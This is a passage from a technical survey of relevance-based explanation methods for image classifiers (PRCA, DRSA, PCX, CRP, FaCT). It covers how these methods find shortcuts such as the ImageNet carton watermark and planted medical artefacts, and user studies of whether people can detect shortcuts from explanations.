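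Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method for finding the main directions in data. Its uncentred form uses E[aaᵀ], which doesn't include the context vector. This matters when a layer responds strongly to something the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the score equals the second of two activations, and two images have activations (4, 0) and (0, 2). PCA picks out the first neuron because its activation is larger, while PRCA picks out the second because the first has no relevance in either image.

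Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on 50 ImageNet classes by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels from each image, most relevant first, and filling the gaps from the surroundings. They recorded the class score after each step and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means the class score fell sooner, so the heatmap located the evidence better. For VGG16 with LRP, the area was 5.97 for the full heatmap. It was 5.36 for a heatmap restricted to the single best PRCA direction, compared with 7.92 for the best PCA direction and 7.67 for the most relevant channel.

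One direction out of 512 scored better than the full heatmap, probably because it left out negative relevance that hid weaker positive evidence. Leaving out negative relevance helps in a test of how fast a score falls, but an auditor may also need to know what counted against the class. The advantage also depended on the network. On NFNet-F0, a newer convolutional network, the PRCA direction scored 3.84 and the full heatmap 3.75, where lower is better.

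Positive and negative relevance can also cancel within a larger subspace. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) therefore changes the PRCA objective so that it can't become negative, and reports that this change is crucial for finding the structure a subtask depends on.

### Separating the parts of the evidence

PRCA finds what is most relevant overall, which may be a mixture of several patterns that tend to occur together. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) is meant to separate them. For subspace k and activation vector n, it keeps only positive relevance, R⁺ₖₙ = max(0, Rₖₙ), and chooses the rotation that maximises

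J = (meanₖ √Sₖ)², where Sₖ = √(meanₙ (R⁺ₖₙ)²)

Squaring gives extra weight to the examples in which a subspace is especially relevant, so each subspace tends to specialise. The square root in J favours balance between subspaces. For example, J is 5 when the values of Sₖ are 5 and 5, but 4 when they are 9 and 1. Without the square root, one subspace could take most of the relevance.

Two neurons and two images are enough to compare DRSA with PCA. Let the first neuron respond to balls and the second to courts, let the score be the sum of their activations, and let the images have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). The context vector is (1, 1) for both images. PCA and PRCA both choose the direction (1, 1)/√2, which combines ball and court, and leave the difference between them as the second direction. DRSA keeps the two patterns apart:

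| Method | First direction, images 1 and 2 | Second direction, images 1 and 2 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA or PRCA | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| DRSA | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 2.24 |

In this example, DRSA's directions are the original neurons. If a rotation had mixed balls and courts across both neurons, DRSA would find the same two patterns as combinations of those neurons.

Unlike PRCA's objective, DRSA's can't be solved directly. The algorithm starts from a random rotation and improves it in small steps, making the directions perpendicular again after each step. Chormai and colleagues run it three times per class and keep the best result.

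### The four parts of "basketball"

For "basketball", Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the tenth convolutional layer of VGG16. They took 500 training images and 20 random positions in each, which gave 10,000 pairs of activation and context vectors. They divided the activation space of the layer's 512 channels into four subspaces of 128 dimensions each.

The ordinary heatmap of a basketball photograph shows relevance on the players, the ball and the court together. In the four DRSA heatmaps, the positive relevance falls mainly on the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, respectively. Each heatmap can also contain negative relevance. The separate heatmaps make it easier for an auditor to notice the relevance on faces and ask whether a classifier should use them as evidence for basketball.

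The names of the sub-strategies come from looking at the heatmaps, and sub-strategies for other classes are harder to name. Chormai and colleagues describe the evidence for "zebra" in one place as the animal's shape, texture and environment, and elsewhere as four parts: the body, the legs, the top of the body and "other features". The objective also favours parts of similar size, so if faces turn out to have about as much total relevance as the ball, this may partly reflect the method.

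### What the patch-removal test rewards

To test whether the parts are distinct, the researchers changed the patch-removal procedure. They ranked the patches separately for each of the four heatmaps, and at each step they removed the next patches from all four rankings. For a basketball photograph, this would remove some of the ball, court, faces and outfits from the start.

| Explanation | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
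|---|---|---|
| Unsplit heatmap | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | – |
| DRSA without the context vector | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 |

NetDissect groups channels by the labelled concept that their activations overlap with most. One variant of DRSA replaces the context vector with the activations, so it looks for distinct patterns whether or not the classifier relies on them.

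On VGG16, DRSA improves on the unsplit heatmap by 3.16 points, but random subspaces already give 1.90 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using four rankings instead of one, so the other four-way splits are a fairer comparison for DRSA than the unsplit heatmap. DRSA still did best on VGG16, but on NFNet-F0 it tied with the variant that ignores relevance. In that network, the patterns that stand out in the activations may already be the ones that matter for the prediction.

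The test also favours parts that lie in different places. Suppose two subspaces represent the colour and the shape of the same ball. Their rankings would start with the same patches, so using both would remove little more than using one. A split into the left and right halves of the ball could score better, although we would learn less from it about what the classifier uses. Chormai and colleagues chose the test on the assumption that patterns in convolutional networks are spatially separate. The test therefore can't show whether DRSA would settle whether the woodpecker's colour or shape mattered, which the heatmap left open.

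An analysis of six butterfly classes is more encouraging on this point, though it relies on visual inspection. Of the eight subspaces shared between the classes, one responded to white dots on both monarch and admiral butterflies. Others responded to the monarch's orange and black texture and to the orange pattern on the admiral's wings. The method can apparently separate some features close together on the same wing.

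Some photographs in the ImageNet class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, and one of four DRSA subspaces highlighted it. To test this subspace against a known answer, the researchers labelled 100 other carton images by hand, 42 of which had the watermark. The subspace's relevance separated images with and without the watermark with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best cluster from a version of SpRAy. The gap is modest for a sample of 100 images. It could be larger where the watermark's position varies, because these watermarks are usually near the centre, which helps SpRAy.

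They also pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the images from four classes that VGG16 tends to confuse with cartons, and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. The watermark subspace also contained other evidence, so they subtracted only its relevance above the class average from the carton score. This recovered 3.6 percentage points, so the subspace captured much of the watermark's effect.

### Choosing the layer and the number of subspaces

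The analyst chooses to use four subspaces, and DRSA will divide any class into four parts. Chormai and colleagues repeated their comparison with 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces and at three layers of VGG16. DRSA did better than the variant without the context vector in most cases, so its advantage doesn't depend on one setting. But these comparisons used the same settings for both methods, so they don't show that "basketball" has four sub-strategies.

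The ball and the court might share a subspace if there are only two, and the outfits might occupy several if there are sixteen. Making all the subspaces the same size is also restrictive, because a simple colour may need far fewer dimensions than the variety of human faces. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) faces the same problem, though its method looks for subspaces in which the data points lie close to one another. It treats the number and sizes of the subspaces as a separate question. DUNE's clustering algorithm infers the number of groups from the data, but only for one neuron at a time.

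The choice of layer also limits which parts the analysis can find. A layer that detects edges has no direction for "outfit", while a layer close to the output may already have combined the outfits with the ball. An auditor could repeat the analysis with several settings and give more weight to a suspicious part that keeps appearing.

### Learned features and a basketball game mistaken for volleyball

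An orthogonal rotation can't produce more directions than the layer has neurons. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, but their features only approximate the layer, so an explanation based on them may describe a slightly different classifier. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this mismatch by making the autoencoder part of the classifier, so that everything after it depends only on its features.

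They also use a B-cos network, whose layers have no biases. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. For each image, the whole network therefore reduces to a weighted sum, and the class score equals the sum of the features' contributions. All classes share the features, so one can compare how the same feature affects two scores.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used this to examine a basketball photograph that the network classified as volleyball. The ordinary heatmaps didn't explain the mistake. Four features, which responded to balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs, contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. One other feature contributed only to the volleyball score, and one only to the basketball score. Much of what DRSA identified as evidence for basketball may therefore be evidence for team sports in general, and analyzing a single class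 can't show the difference.

The features were more consistent than the network's own channels, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.09 on a measure of whether a feature marks similar things in different images. Volunteers in a 38-person study also found them easier to interpret. Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. When the researchers deleted features in order of their contribution, the class score fell faster than when they ordered the features by other measures of importance.

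In one layer, deleting only a few features made accuracy collapse, and those features contributed to every decision. Such features can be essential to the network without explaining why it chose one class over another. FaCT is also of limited use for auditing an existing classifier, because it explains a modified network.

Plain neurons may be more useful than these results suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared how well neurons and autoencoder features explain a language model's choice of verb forms. With integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages slopes along a path, explanations needed somewhat more neurons than features. With an attribution method based on LRP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour. Some of the apparent need for learned features may therefore come from how researchers measure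 relevance.

### Testing which units carry information

Ranking units by relevance always produces a top ten, even if none of those units helps to predict the right answer. In October 2026, *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* added a statistical test to CRP. The network in this study takes 512-letter stretches of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible they are in 12 cell types. Its concepts are motifs, short patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. Motifs are harder to recognise in a heatmap than a ball or a face, so it helps to know which units are worth studying.

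The method computes each unit's relevance for every cell type and groups units with similar relevance into a tree of nested clusters. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether a cluster's relevance adds information about differences between the cell types that the other units don't provide. It moves to smaller clusters only while the results remain significant. To keep the chance of any false finding to 5% in a layer of 32 units, the p-value must be at most 0.0125 for a cluster of eight and 0.0016 for a single unit.

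Testing clusters helps when several units carry the same information. In a simulation, some pairs of units detected motifs that nearly always occurred together. Neither unit added much information beyond the other, so the test needed a lot of data to identify them individually, but it found clusters within almost every pair even in small samples.

In the zebrafish network, the method selected 112 of 352 units across five convolutional layers. The researchers compared the patterns these units detected with a database of known motifs. Units in the first layer matched the motifs of proteins with known roles in the relevant cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm and TP73 in the epidermis. The network received no information about motifs during training, so the matches independently support the selection. The limit on false findings applies to selecting the units, not to matching them with motifs.

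The simulation also included "shortcut" units, which the network used although their motifs had no effect on the outcome. Ranking by relevance selected at least one uninformative unit in almost every run and found only about half of the informative ones. The test kept the rate of false findings close to 5%. But when a shortcut's motif tended to occur with a real motif that the network didn't use, the test also selected the shortcut once the sample was large enough. A source tag on horse photographs would probably pass the test too, because it carries information about the label in that collection. An auditor would need photographs in which the tag and the horses are not correlated to expose it.

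## The carton class: typical and unusual strategies within a class

Splitting a prediction into channels or directions shows which evidence a classifier used, but not whether that mix of evidence is normal for the class. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which Dreyer and colleagues used to group hens and polar bears, compare each prediction with the mixes common in the training data. Like SpRAy, PCX sorts images into clusters, but it uses each channel's total relevance and ignores where in the image that relevance lies. It also scores how unusual each new prediction is.

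### Fitting a mixture to relevance vectors

For every training image of a class, Dreyer and colleagues pass relevance back to one layer and sum each channel's relevance over all positions. They divide by the sum of the absolute values, so each channel's value is a share. Each image is then represented by a vector ν with one entry per channel, or 512 entries in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

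They fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors, which describes the data as K overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(ν) = Σₖ λₖ N(ν; μₖ, Cₖ)

The weight λₖ is the fraction of images in component k, and the mean μₖ is their average mix of evidence. The covariance matrix Cₖ describes how much each channel's relevance varies and which channels vary together. Each component counts as a sub-strategy and its mean as the prototype. The prototype usually doesn't match any real image's vector, so people look at the training images closest to it.

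The logarithm of p(ν) measures how ordinary a new prediction is for the class. PCX assigns the prediction to the component with the highest density, and the difference ν − μₖ shows which channels the prediction uses more or less than is average for that component.

An invented example with two channels shows the arithmetic. Suppose the class "flamingo" has two components, and every share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points:

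| Component | Weight | Red | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in water | 0.6 | 20% | 30% |
| Close-up of the head | 0.4 | 40% | 5% |

A new photograph has 10% red and 40% water. It lies two standard deviations from the first component on each channel, so its squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8. Its squared distance from the second is 36 + 49 = 85. PCX therefore assigns it to "standing in water", with 10 points more water and 10 points less red than that component's average. With two uncorrelated channels, the fraction of a component's images that lie farther out is e^(−8/2), or about 1.8%.

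The covariance can change this result. Red and water may trade off, because a picture with more water has less room for the bird. For differences d₁ and d₂ in standard deviations and a correlation r, the squared distance is

(d₁² − 2r·d₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − r²)

With r = −0.8, the photograph's squared distance falls from 8 to 4.4, and about 11% of the component's images lie farther from the mean. A photograph with 30% red and 40% water differs from the mean by just as much on each channel, but its squared distance is 40 because both channels deviate in the same direction, when they usually vary in opposite directions.

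### Predictions that depart from their prototype

Dreyer and colleagues describe a real flamingo photograph of this kind. Its likelihood is slightly below the ordinary range, and its closest prototype is flamingos standing in water. Water has more relevance in the photograph than in that prototype, and red has less. CRP alone would list feathers, red and water as evidence, but it would not show a viewer that the red channel usually contributes more.

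Unusual predictions can be correct. VGG-16 recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the prediction had a low likelihood because the fence was highly relevant and the channels for head shape were not. It also recognised an ambulance in a very low-resolution image, partly through a channel for blur. An auditor might accept both predictions but still want to know that the model used the fence and the blur to make them.

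*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX to networks that outline floods and detect cars in drone photographs. In one photograph, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because a channel for the side windows of white vehicles contributed more than usual. The detector makes many errors (its F1 score for cars is 0.57), so one example is weak evidence of how many of them PCX would flag, or how many correct detections it would flag too.

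With four components, the car detections separated into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The analysis used a layer in the network's first block, where channels tend to respond to colours and edges, which may partly explain why three of the groups differ by colour. The blurry group contained 11% of the training samples. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into that group.

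### A watermark as the typical strategy

For the ImageNet class "carton", Dreyer and colleagues found that the most relevant channel in VGG-16's prototype responds to the Chinese watermark that DRSA also identified. Chormai and colleagues note that SpRAy had already revealed this shortcut in the same network. The training images with low likelihood included a cluster showing cats sitting in boxes. Channels for cats had high relevance for "carton" in these images, and the network's predictions had high confidence. When the researchers fitted eight components instead of one, the cat images had their own prototype.

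An auditor who examined only the outliers would have found the cats but missed the watermark. The likelihood measures how common a mix of evidence is in the training data, whether or not the evidence is legitimate. As more images share a shortcut, the prototypes move towards it and predictions that use it look more typical. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that PCX can check new predictions automatically once people have examined the prototypes. This is safe only if someone has rejected the watermark prototype. Otherwise, PCX would accept a watermarked picture as a typical carton.

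Experiments on edited images confirm that the watermark affects predictions. Many carton images in ImageNet's training set have the watermark, but none in the validation set do. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image. Without it, ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images. With it, ResNet-50 recognised 88% of the cartons, while its accuracy across all classes fell to 49%. The watermark improved carton recognition in all the networks they compared, by 26.7 percentage points on average.

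Other classes are affected too. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random Chinese characters at random positions in images and tested 20 networks, including VGG-16. The characters clearly raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", the class where CRP had helped find a watermark. In GoogLeNet, they strongly affected 285 of the 1,000 class scores, lowering some of them.

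The evidence about the cats is weaker because it comes only from relevance. Painting the cats out of the photographs would show whether the network relies on them to recognise the boxes.

### Planted shortcuts in medical data

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested how well these methods reveal a dominant shortcut. For half the patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, they added noise to one second of the heart recording (ECG). SpRAy, applied to a hidden layer, grouped the altered recordings together, but the group did not appear as an outlier. PCX produced a prototype with high relevance on two channels that respond to the noise. This prototype covered 50% of the test recordings for that condition, the same proportion they had altered.

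PCX did not isolate every shortcut. In chest X-rays, pacemakers are more common among patients with an enlarged heart, and SpRAy found a clear outlier cluster of images with pacemakers. None of the PCX prototypes clearly corresponded to these images. Instead, a channel that seems to respond to pacemakers and similar objects had high relevance in every prototype. Comparing prototypes shows only how they differ, so an auditor also has to inspect the channels they share. For a vision transformer trained on endoscopy images, Pahde and colleagues found prototypes that differed in clinically valid features, and none that focused mainly on the artefact.

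### Testing the assignments on known groups

Nobody has a list of a network's true sub-strategies to compare the components with, so Dreyer and colleagues used related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, as stand-ins for eight sub-strategies. They fitted prototypes to half the training images and measured how often PCX assigned the other images to the right group. Random assignment would be right 12.5% of the time. They also used AUC to measure how well the likelihood separated these images from images of five other classes in the same animal family.

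For faithfulness, they silenced channels in the order of their relevance in the nearest prototype and recorded how far the class score fell. Stability is the similarity between prototypes fitted to different subsets of the data. Each cell gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers, and higher is better throughout:

| Channel values | Correct group (%) | Outlier AUC (×100) | Faithfulness | Stability |
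|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 |
| Gradient times input | 56.2, 66.3, 50.8 | 70.4, 78.3, 72.9 | 12.2, 14.2, 6.7 | 91.8, 90.7, 84.1 |
| Two-rule composite | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 | 12.6, 13.6, 7.5 | 98.1, 99.0, 99.0 |
| Maximum activation | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |

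Relevance from the epsilon rule assigned 1.7 to 2.1 times as many images correctly as maximum activations did, but improved faithfulness by only 3% to 17%. Relevance is clearly better for telling these groups apart, but an activation-based prototype ranks the important channels almost as well.

PCX may separate sub-strategies within a class less well than it separates the animal classes in this test. The network learned to distinguish those classes, but it was not trained to distinguish two kinds of carton photograph. Relevance also starts from a particular class score, which may help to separate classes, but within a single class every backward pass starts from the same score.

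The results also depend on the propagation rule. The composite that people often prefer for heatmaps gave more stable prototypes but sorted the images less well, probably because its positive-only rule discards evidence that distinguishes similar classes. The epsilon rule and gradient times input gave nearly identical results for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as expected in ReLU networks. Their results differed on EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different activation function.

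### How many components to fit

The analyst chooses how many components to fit, as with DRSA's subspaces. For the class "fireboat", a single prototype showed boats spraying a little water. Using more components separated boats with fountains from boats without them. For "American eagle", four components distinguished flying birds, sitting birds and close-ups of heads.

More components improve group assignment and outlier detection but make the prototypes less stable, so another sample of images may produce different ones. Adding prototypes hardly changes faithfulness when the test removes all the channels in turn, but improves it when the test removes only the top 10%, presumably because one of the prototypes is likely to be close to the image being explained.

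Dreyer and colleagues leave automatic selection of the number to future work. *ProtoSeam* (2026) applies a simple check to a ResNet-34's embeddings, the vectors the network uses to represent images. For each ImageNet class, it fits a one-component and a two-component mixture to the images' distances from the class mean. It counts a class as a genuine mixture if the smaller component has at least 15% of the weight and the two means are at least two standard deviations apart. By this criterion, 706 of the 1,000 classes are mixtures.

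Many classes therefore probably need more than one prototype, although embeddings describe how the network represents an image, whereas relevance describes what the network used for its prediction. The check can also miss groups. If two equally large groups lie at 0 and 10 on a line, the class mean is 5 and both groups are 5 away from it, so their distances don't distinguish them.

The number of training images limits how many components can be fitted to a class, because each component needs its own covariance matrix. For 512 channels, that matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so with eight components each matrix is estimated from about 160 images. CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, has about 30 training images per class.

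When a component has fewer images than channels, its images do not vary at all in some directions. In the two-channel example, a component with only two images would be a line, and any new image off that line would be infinitely unusual. Fitting software usually avoids this by adding a small constant to every variance, but the constant can then largely determine which images count as outliers. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points. This affects rare sub-strategies most, including rare shortcuts.

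One can avoid covariances by using k-means, which finds only cluster centres, and assigning each image to the nearest centre. This lowered the share of correct assignments from 56.4% to 55.7%, from 66.5% to 62.8%, and from 71.3% to 66.9%. The loss is modest and may be worth accepting for small classes.

### Images from outside the training data

The likelihood can also flag images that don't belong to any class the network knows, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Dreyer and colleagues mixed normal test images with unrelated ones, such as textures and scenes, and measured how well several scores separated them. Softmax confidence is the highest class probability, and the energy method combines all the class scores into one number. The Mahalanobis method measures distances like those in the worked example, but between activations. The table gives average AUCs, multiplied by 100,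 over three networks and four sets of unrelated images:

| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX did best on the bird photographs, and the energy method was slightly ahead on the other two datasets. The energy method's low average for birds comes mostly from EfficientNet-B0. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18 it averaged about 95 and 96, while PCX averaged about 98 and 99. All the PCX results used one prototype per class, so they support modelling relevance but do not test whether dividing a class into sub-strategies helps.

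PCX's advantage over the other detectors is that someone can look up why it made a mistake. In one case, it accepted a blurry scene that VGG-16 had classified as "Windsor tie". The channel with the highest relevance responded to blur, which was also relevant in the prototype because many training photographs of ties have low resolution. PCX accepted the scene because the network's evidence for it matched a shortcut common in the class.

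## The black-border study: whether people can read the explanations

CRP, DRSA and PCX rely on a person to look at heatmaps and example images and decide what the classifier used. In most of the cases so far, that person had helped develop the method. In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people without special training could use CRP to recognise a shortcut, and whether ordinary heatmaps worked as well.

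### Two networks, one of which uses the border

The researchers trained two copies of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 for one more pass through the images. For one copy, they put a thick black border around the training images of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border was evidence for those classes. For the other, they put the border around every image, so it carried no information about the class.

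They then added the border to new images from the 30 classes and cropped it out again to measure its effect. For the network trained to use the border, cropping lowered the class score of every image in the study by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average. For the other network, the score changed by less than 2%. The study therefore included no cases where the border had a small effect, and such cases would probably be harder to judge.

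The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw one of five kinds of explanation, with 25 people per kind, and judged 14 examples, seven from each network. For each example, they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the border affected the prediction, and rated how confident they were and how clear the explanation was.

Four groups each saw one heatmap per image, made with LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or integrated gradients, depending on the group. The CRP group saw a conditional heatmap, the relevant part of the image, reference examples and a short text label for each of the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer. A program called MILAN generated the initial labels, and the researchers, who knew about the border, refined some of them.

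### How often participants were right

| Explanation | "Yes" when the border mattered (%) | "No" when it did not (%) | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference examples | 89.1 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | 68.6 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| LRP | 69.7 | 43.4 | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

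Guessing would give 50% in the first three columns. The separate "yes" and "no" rates for LRP and SHAP can be calculated from their accuracy and F1 scores, given that each group made 175 judgements about each network.

CRP was the most useful explanation, and the people who saw it were more accurate than those given any other method, by a statistically significant margin. The LRP group answered "yes" 69.7% of the time when the border mattered, but also 56.6% of the time when it didn't, so the heatmaps did little to help them distinguish the two cases. One likely reason is that the heatmaps sometimes showed a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that didn't use it.

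CRP divides up the same relevance as LRP, so its advantage must come from what participants saw in addition to the overall heatmap. This could be the separate heatmaps, the reference examples or the labels. A label that mentioned a dark frame could have revealed the answer. Testing another group with the same display but no labels would have shown how much the labels contributed.

### Screening 100 models

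With CRP, participants wrongly blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases in which it had no effect. This is the false-alarm rate, and its practical importance depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose an auditor screens 100 models, of which 5 use a particular shortcut, and judges one explanation per model as accurately as the participants did:

| Explanation | Flagged, of the 5 with the shortcut | Flagged, of the 95 without it | Flagged models that have the shortcut |
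|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference examples | 4.5 | 26.0 | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.7 | 45.0 | 8% |
| LRP | 3.5 | 53.7 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.7 | 47.8 | 5% |

Even with CRP, about six of every seven flagged models would be false alarms. With integrated gradients, a flagged model would hardly be more likely to have the shortcut than one picked at random. A "no" from a CRP reader is more reliable than a "yes". Of the roughly 70 models the auditor would clear, on average only about 0.5 would have the shortcut.

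Looking at more images per model could help. If the auditor flagged a model only after answering "yes" for three images in a row, and the errors were independent, the flagged models would include about 3.5 of the 5 faulty ones and 2 of the 95 sound ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a propagation rule that tends to put relevance on the border will do so in many images, and the auditor will make the same mistake each time. Cropping the border out of the flagged models' images would be a more direct check.

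The rates may also differ outside the study. Half of the study's examples came from the network that used the border, and people who rarely see a real shortcut might become less likely to answer "yes". An attentive specialist might also do better than the Mechanical Turk participants, who may have spent hours on other tasks beforehand, as Achtibat and colleagues point out.

### Confidence and clarity as guides to accuracy

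The integrated gradients group was the most confident and the least accurate. The Grad-CAM group was the least confident, although it was more accurate than the other three heatmap groups. Clarity ratings were even more misleading, because their order was almost exactly the reverse of the order for accuracy. Participants found LRP and integrated gradients the clearest and CRP the least clear.

Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP's display may have overwhelmed some people. They had to compare four channels and several sets of pictures, whereas a sharp heatmap looks like a finished answer. The clarity ratings differ by only a few points, and nobody saw more than one kind of explanation, so the exact order may not replicate. Still, a team that chooses its audit tool by asking users which explanation they find clearest could easily choose one of the worst.

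An earlier experiment also found that LRP heatmaps helped people only slightly. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's results on them. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples. Those who saw the heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, and were no more confident.

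The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the comparison shows how little they could predict.

The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a heatmap can point to, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% without. People without heatmaps mentioned the background and colour more often. Focusing on features a heatmap can point to could be a disadvantage in an audit, because a shortcut may well be a general property of the image, such as blur or lighting.

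### When nobody has named the shortcut

The border study's main limitation is that participants knew what to look for. They had to check one named feature in a known place, whereas an auditor of a new classifier may not know which feature to suspect. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and leave unknown artefacts to future work.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes changed its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

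They tested three types of explanation:

- heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation
- TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images
- influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction

LRP was not among them, so the results say nothing direct about LRP or CRP.

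For the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which two identical images score 1 and two random ones score well below 0.1. An ideal heatmap for a faulty network would mark the tag and nothing else. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
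| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the heatmaps reveal the tag to someone who looks at a tagged image. But the normal network's heatmaps also mark the tag, although that network doesn't use it. For dog photographs, the normal network's gradient heatmaps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71). The border study found the same kind of false alarm with different methods. Blur was much harder to detect, with scores of only 0.13 to 0.21 for the faulty network on hand X-rays.

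The bottom row represents an auditor who happens to see only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this person. Guided backpropagation supports this conclusion, since its heatmaps are nearly the same for both networks. The other scores, from 0.35 to 0.39, count as weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so those heatmaps did differ. However, an auditor normally has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and a heatmap of an untagged image can't point to a tag.

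They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some had been warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. Without an explanation, the median rating for the faulty network was 4 in both groups. Among participants who had no warning, SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions each lowered it to 3, which is more hesitant but not a rejection. With influence functions, the normal network also got a 3. The median for the faulty network fell to 2 only among participants who had both TCAV and the warning.

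TCAV can test only the concepts that someone supplies, so someone must already suspect the right one. Methods that find concepts automatically avoid this problem in principle. Adebayo and colleagues examined one of them, ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. Its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

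These results seem to conflict with the discoveries of the aeroplane padding and the watermarks on safes, which nobody had suspected. The difference may be partly due to how people searched for images to explain. A heatmap can reveal a tag only if someone explains an image that contains it, for the class associated with it. SpRAy meets this condition by processing every image of a class, and a CRP user can look up the images in which a channel is most relevant. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) take a similar approach to sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They collect patterns that recur in a classifier's explanations and present them for people to check. This revealed that one classifier used laughter to predict applause.

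But the people who found the padding and the watermarks were experts in their own methods, and nobody knows how many other shortcuts they missed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, but its measure doesn't involve human readers. Repeating the border study without telling participants about the border would be more informative.

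### Whether readers object to what they see

Many recent user studies instead test whether people can understand the concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts and described the concepts in a word or two. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked out the image that didn't belong in a set. Participants in *VisionLogic* (2025) used explanations to learn which class a model would predict. People could do very well on all these tasks when the concept is a watermark, because a watermark is easy to recognise and name and may help them predict the output.

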